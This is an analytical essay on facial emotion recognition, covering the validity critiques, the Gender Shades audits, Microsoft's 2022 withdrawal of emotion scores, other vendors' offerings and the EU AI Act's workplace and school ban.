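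The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota considered a system, based on Microsoft's tools, that would use a webcam to estimate students' emotions. The teacher would see an overview of the class and could change the lesson to keep students engaged. Whittaker and colleagues asked how a student could contest a rating, and what a teacher should do if the system rated some students happy and others angry. They found no evidence that the university had told students about the pilot. More accurate scores would not resolve the complaint about consent, and a student who disputes an anger score has little evidence except their own account of how they felt.

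In 2018 the institute called for strict regulation and for a right of communities to reject the technology. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. A news story on Courteville Group's website quoted the institute's view that the field was "built on markedly shaky foundations" and gave examples of systems already on sale for vetting job seekers, testing criminal suspects for signs of deception and setting insurance prices.

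### Would equal scores be enough?

The companies the institute criticised included HireVue, which sells video interview software. A spokeswoman replied that its technology had helped "remove the very significant human bias in the existing hiring process", according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*. This defence has some force, because employers who give up software go back to human judgement, which may be worse. Rhue herself cited researchers who argue that biased algorithms should be compared with biased people rather than with perfect fairness.

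Even if HireVue's software is less biased than human interviewers, the company still needs evidence that its scores predict something relevant to the job. An employer could remove interviewers' bias by drawing names from a hat, but the draw would not measure applicants' suitability. And if recruiters still make the final decision, their bias remains and may combine with the software's.

By the same reasoning, equal average scores for two groups do not prove that a measure is valid, and a valid measure does not always produce them. Suppose a vendor adjusted its software until Black and white players had the same average anger score at every level of smiling. This would remove the disparity Rhue reported in 2018, but the scores could still have nothing to do with anger. Software that ignored the photograph and picked a random number would also give both groups the same average. Conversely,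 a perfectly valid measure would give unequal averages if one group really were angrier when photographed.

Racial disparities can still be evidence about whether emotion scores are valid. If two people feel the same and look the same apart from race, a difference in their scores means that at least one score is wrong. Disagreement between vendors is also evidence, and it doesn't require comparing races. If two services give the same photograph incompatible readings, at least one is wrong, and an auditor can establish this without knowing what the person felt. Rhue's finding that the three services were highly inconsistent with one another therefore supports the AI Now Institute's objection more directly than her basketball results do.

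A defender could make a narrower claim, that the software only describes expressions and customers must decide what they mean. Amazon's warning to its customers suggests a similar position. This claim is easier to test, because trained observers can record whether a brow is lowered or a mouth turned up, and better data could then reduce unequal errors. But software that only describes expressions loses most of its appeal to employers, because a recruiter has little use for knowing how often an applicant lowered their brow unless it reveals something about the applicant.

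The objection may not rule out other uses. An advertiser who compares the reactions of thousands of viewers to two films needs only a signal that is right slightly more often than chance, provided that its errors affect both films equally. In the story carried by Courteville Group, the founder of a company developing emotional-response technology supported restrictions but warned that they should not hamper all work in the field. A ban limited to important decisions would not affect the advertiser. It would be harder to apply to the St. Thomas classroom, where the teacher would have seen only a summary of the class and no student would have received a grade based on it.

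## Why did Microsoft withdraw emotion inference, and did outside audits cause it?

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering emotion scores to new customers of its Face API, along with six other attributes (gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup). Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using all seven. Rhue had published her audit three and a half years earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that outside auditors forced the change. Microsoft's explanation is closer to the AI Now Institute's objection, that emotion scores lack validity, than to Rhue's finding of a racial disparity.

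### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft gave three reasons specific to emotion inference. Experts did not agree on what an emotion is, the link between expression and feeling did not generalize across uses, regions or demographic groups, and the technology raised privacy concerns. Microsoft also said that customers could use any of the attributes it considered sensitive to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. This broader concern helps explain why Microsoft also withdrew age inference, even though age estimates can be checked against people's actual ages.

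Microsoft kept face recognition, unlike emotion inference, but required new customers to apply for access and gave existing ones a year to get their uses approved. It also offered customers tools for measuring the fairness of face matching on their own data and for flagging photographs that were too dark or blurred. These are remedies for a product that does a worthwhile task unevenly, and Microsoft proposed none like them for emotion scores.

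Microsoft withdrew emotion inference alongside a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI products. It had launched the first version internally in autumn 2019, and Fortune (2022) traced the 27-page replacement to a review that began in 2020. In a companion post, Microsoft linked the decision to a requirement called "Fit for Purpose", under which its teams assess a system's validity at the outset.

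Microsoft kept the technology for "controlled accessibility scenarios" such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. This exception is hard to reconcile with the scientific objections, because a scowl is no better evidence of anger when a blind person's phone detects it. A defender could answer that sighted people guess at feelings from faces all the time, and that the app lets blind people do the same. Microsoft also controls how its own app uses the scores, whereas a Face API customer could feed them into a hiring system without Microsoft's knowledge.

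### Google's earlier decisions

Google had similar doubts. In 2020 its company-wide ethics panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotion, but Google kept the four-label service it had released in 2015. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters in 2021 that inferring emotions could be insensitive, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings.

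A separate committee in Google's cloud division blocked a plan to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2021 it also put the four existing labels under review. Google was considering a replacement that would describe movements such as frowning and smiling without interpreting them.

Reuters does not mention Rhue in its account of these decisions, and Microsoft does not mention her in its announcement.

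### The retest of Gender Shades

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides the best evidence that an outside audit can change a vendor's product, though it concerns gender rather than emotion. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three services from the original Gender Shades audit and added two more, from Amazon and a small company called Kairos.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 with the companies' names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018. The delay gave the companies time to respond, and naming competitors together gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through all five services.

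| Vendor | In Gender Shades? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three original vendors improved most for darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst in the Gender Shades audit. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Together with the timing, this makes it very likely that the audit influenced at least those two.

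The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for either company. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, Amazon would have improved by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft did, without appearing in Gender Shades. If the rate had been 31%, Amazon would not have improved at all. The retest cannot distinguish these cases or show how much the three audited vendors would have improved without the audit. Gender Shades also affected Kairos, which had responded to it publicly.

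The new error rates may also understate how often the vendors' software makes mistakes. The researchers had not given the vendors the portraits, but the Gender Shades paper contained enough information to reassemble the set, so a vendor could have tuned its software to those faces. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

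Some changes that followed the Gender Shades audit may have had other causes. Raji and Buolamwini listed Microsoft's AI ethics committee among the organisational changes after the audit and dated it to March 2018. But Reuters reported that Microsoft had set up its ethics committee in 2017, before Gender Shades was public.

The retest did not cover emotion scores, and the vendors responded to Gender Shades by fixing their products rather than withdrawing them. By August 2018 Microsoft had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5% on the Gender Shades benchmark, yet it withdrew the gender label in 2022. So unequal error rates of the kind Gender Shades measured are unlikely to be the main reason for the withdrawal.

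### Explaining the emotion decision

When Microsoft explained the new Standard, it credited outside research on speech recognition. A March 2020 academic study had found that speech-to-text software from several technology companies made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft wrote that it had considered the findings, concluded that its testing had neglected the diversity of people's speech, hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings. For the emotion decision, it credited only "experts inside and outside the company".

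This contrast is only weak evidence that Rhue's audit was not the main cause. Microsoft did not name the speech study's authors either, and it had an obvious motive not to publicise a finding that its software scored Black men as more contemptuous. Rhue may also have been one of the unnamed experts or have influenced them.

The reasons Microsoft gave are better evidence of what influenced its decision. They closely follow criticisms that the AI Now Institute and Barrett and colleagues had published in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues had also quoted Microsoft's website. Rhue's results bear directly on only one of the three reasons specific to emotion, the failure to generalise across demographic groups.

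Microsoft may also have expected regulation. In 2021 EU lawmakers were working on the AI Act, which would require companies to vet systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Microsoft, Google and IBM told Reuters they would welcome clear rules. But if Microsoft had wanted only to comply, it could have barred the regulated uses and kept selling to everyone else. Instead it withdrew the scores from advertisers as well as employers.

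Reputation probably mattered too. After the protests for racial equity in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until the United States had a federal law governing it. This made facial analysis a sensitive product around the time the review of the Standard began. The audits could still have played a part, because they had helped to make it sensitive. Civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades in letters calling for limits on the technology.

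Microsoft's own words best support another explanation, that it could not control how customers used the scores. It declined to provide "open-ended API access" to emotion inference but kept the capability for its own app. It had been similarly cautious with Custom Neural Voice, software that imitates a person's voice. After more than two years of debate, Microsoft released it only to approved customers and required the speaker's consent.

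Still, a lack of control does not explain why Microsoft restricted voice imitation but withdrew emotion scores. The difference is probably that a synthetic voice works as its seller claims, so the danger lies mainly in how people use it. Microsoft doubted that emotion scores worked as intended, even when used by a well-meaning customer.

### Who still sells emotion scores?

The Emotional AI Lab, an academic research group, pointed out in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference applied only to the Azure Face service. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft had promised only careful analysis.

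Microsoft later narrowed this gap through its contracts. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers covers its AI services generally, including speech and generative AI. It forbids customers to infer emotional states from facial expressions, movements or speech patterns, even for low-stakes uses such as advertising. Customers who break the rule may lose access, but Microsoft has to detect the violation first, whereas removing a score from the API stops everyone from using it.

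Microsoft has since relaxed part of its 2022 decision. As of April 2026, its *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists only emotion and gender as retired. Customers with a "responsible use case" can ask for access to the age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup attributes.

Other vendors still offer emotion scores. In September 2026, the *FaceDetail* reference page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still listed emotions among the attributes returned for a face. The labels now include fear, which was not among the seven that Kyriakou and colleagues found. Amazon forbids uses that violate the AI Act but leaves customers to work out which uses those are.

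Five years later, Google's review had not led it to remove its four emotion labels. Google Cloud's *偵測圖片中的臉孔和臉部特徵*, the Chinese edition of its guide to detecting faces, still included sample code for all four in August 2026. Face++ was still advertising emotion and beauty scores, with a free trial, in December 2025, and Tencent Cloud, another Chinese vendor, offered both in May 2026. Developers who lost access to Microsoft's emotion scores could therefore use another vendor's.

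These differences are also evidence about why Microsoft withdrew emotion inference. If reports of racial disparities had been enough to make vendors withdraw, the vendors with reported disparities would all have stopped selling emotion scores.

| Vendor | Who reported a racial disparity in its emotion scores? | What happened to the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rhue; Kyriakou and colleagues | Withdrawn from general sale in 2022–23 |
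| Face++ | Rhue | Still on offer in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Kyriakou and colleagues | Still on offer in September 2026 |
| Google | Nobody; Kyriakou and colleagues looked and found none | New labels blocked by 2021; the original four still on offer in August 2026 |

Of the three vendors with a reported disparity, only Microsoft withdrew its scores, while Google restricted its plans without a reported disparity. An audit was evidently not enough to make a vendor withdraw, and Google's decision suggests that a reported disparity was not necessary for a vendor to hold back. However, four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in many other ways. Rhue's findings could still have strengthened the case for withdrawal inside Microsoft.

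### The European prohibition

The AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and also covers supplying a system for that specific purpose. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. A vendor can apparently still sell a general-purpose emotion API, but an employer cannot use it to monitor its staff's moods.

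The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. *Recital 18*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists anger and contempt among the emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. An airline can therefore use software that detects a tired pilot.

The European Commission's guidelines also distinguish an expression from the feeling behind it. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that detecting a smile does not count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does. Under this distinction, the replacement that Google considered in 2021 would be permitted, but an employer's use of Amazon's "angry" label to judge staff probably would not be, even though Amazon warns that the label describes only how a face looks.

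Whether the ban applies depends on the setting as well as the technology. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, another law firm's summary, lists a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice as a use the ban does not cover. The call centre could not track its employees' emotions this way without a medical or safety reason. The classroom system that the University of St. Thomas considered would probably be illegal at a European university, even if the teacher saw only a summary, because the software would first have to infer the emotions of individual students.

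In the Act's preamble, lawmakers cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as its main shortcomings, according to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page. The review by Barrett and colleagues used the same three tests, so the influence of the scientific criticism is much easier to trace here than that of any audit. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says the Act also acknowledges objections about discrimination and the unequal power of employers and workers.

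The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this prohibition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The amendment matters more for emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools. Such systems may count as "high-risk", a category that carries duties such as risk assessment, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. The EU postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and law enforcement. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complained in *AI Omnibus deal* that lawmakers had added new prohibitions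 without addressing the use of emotion recognition on migrants.
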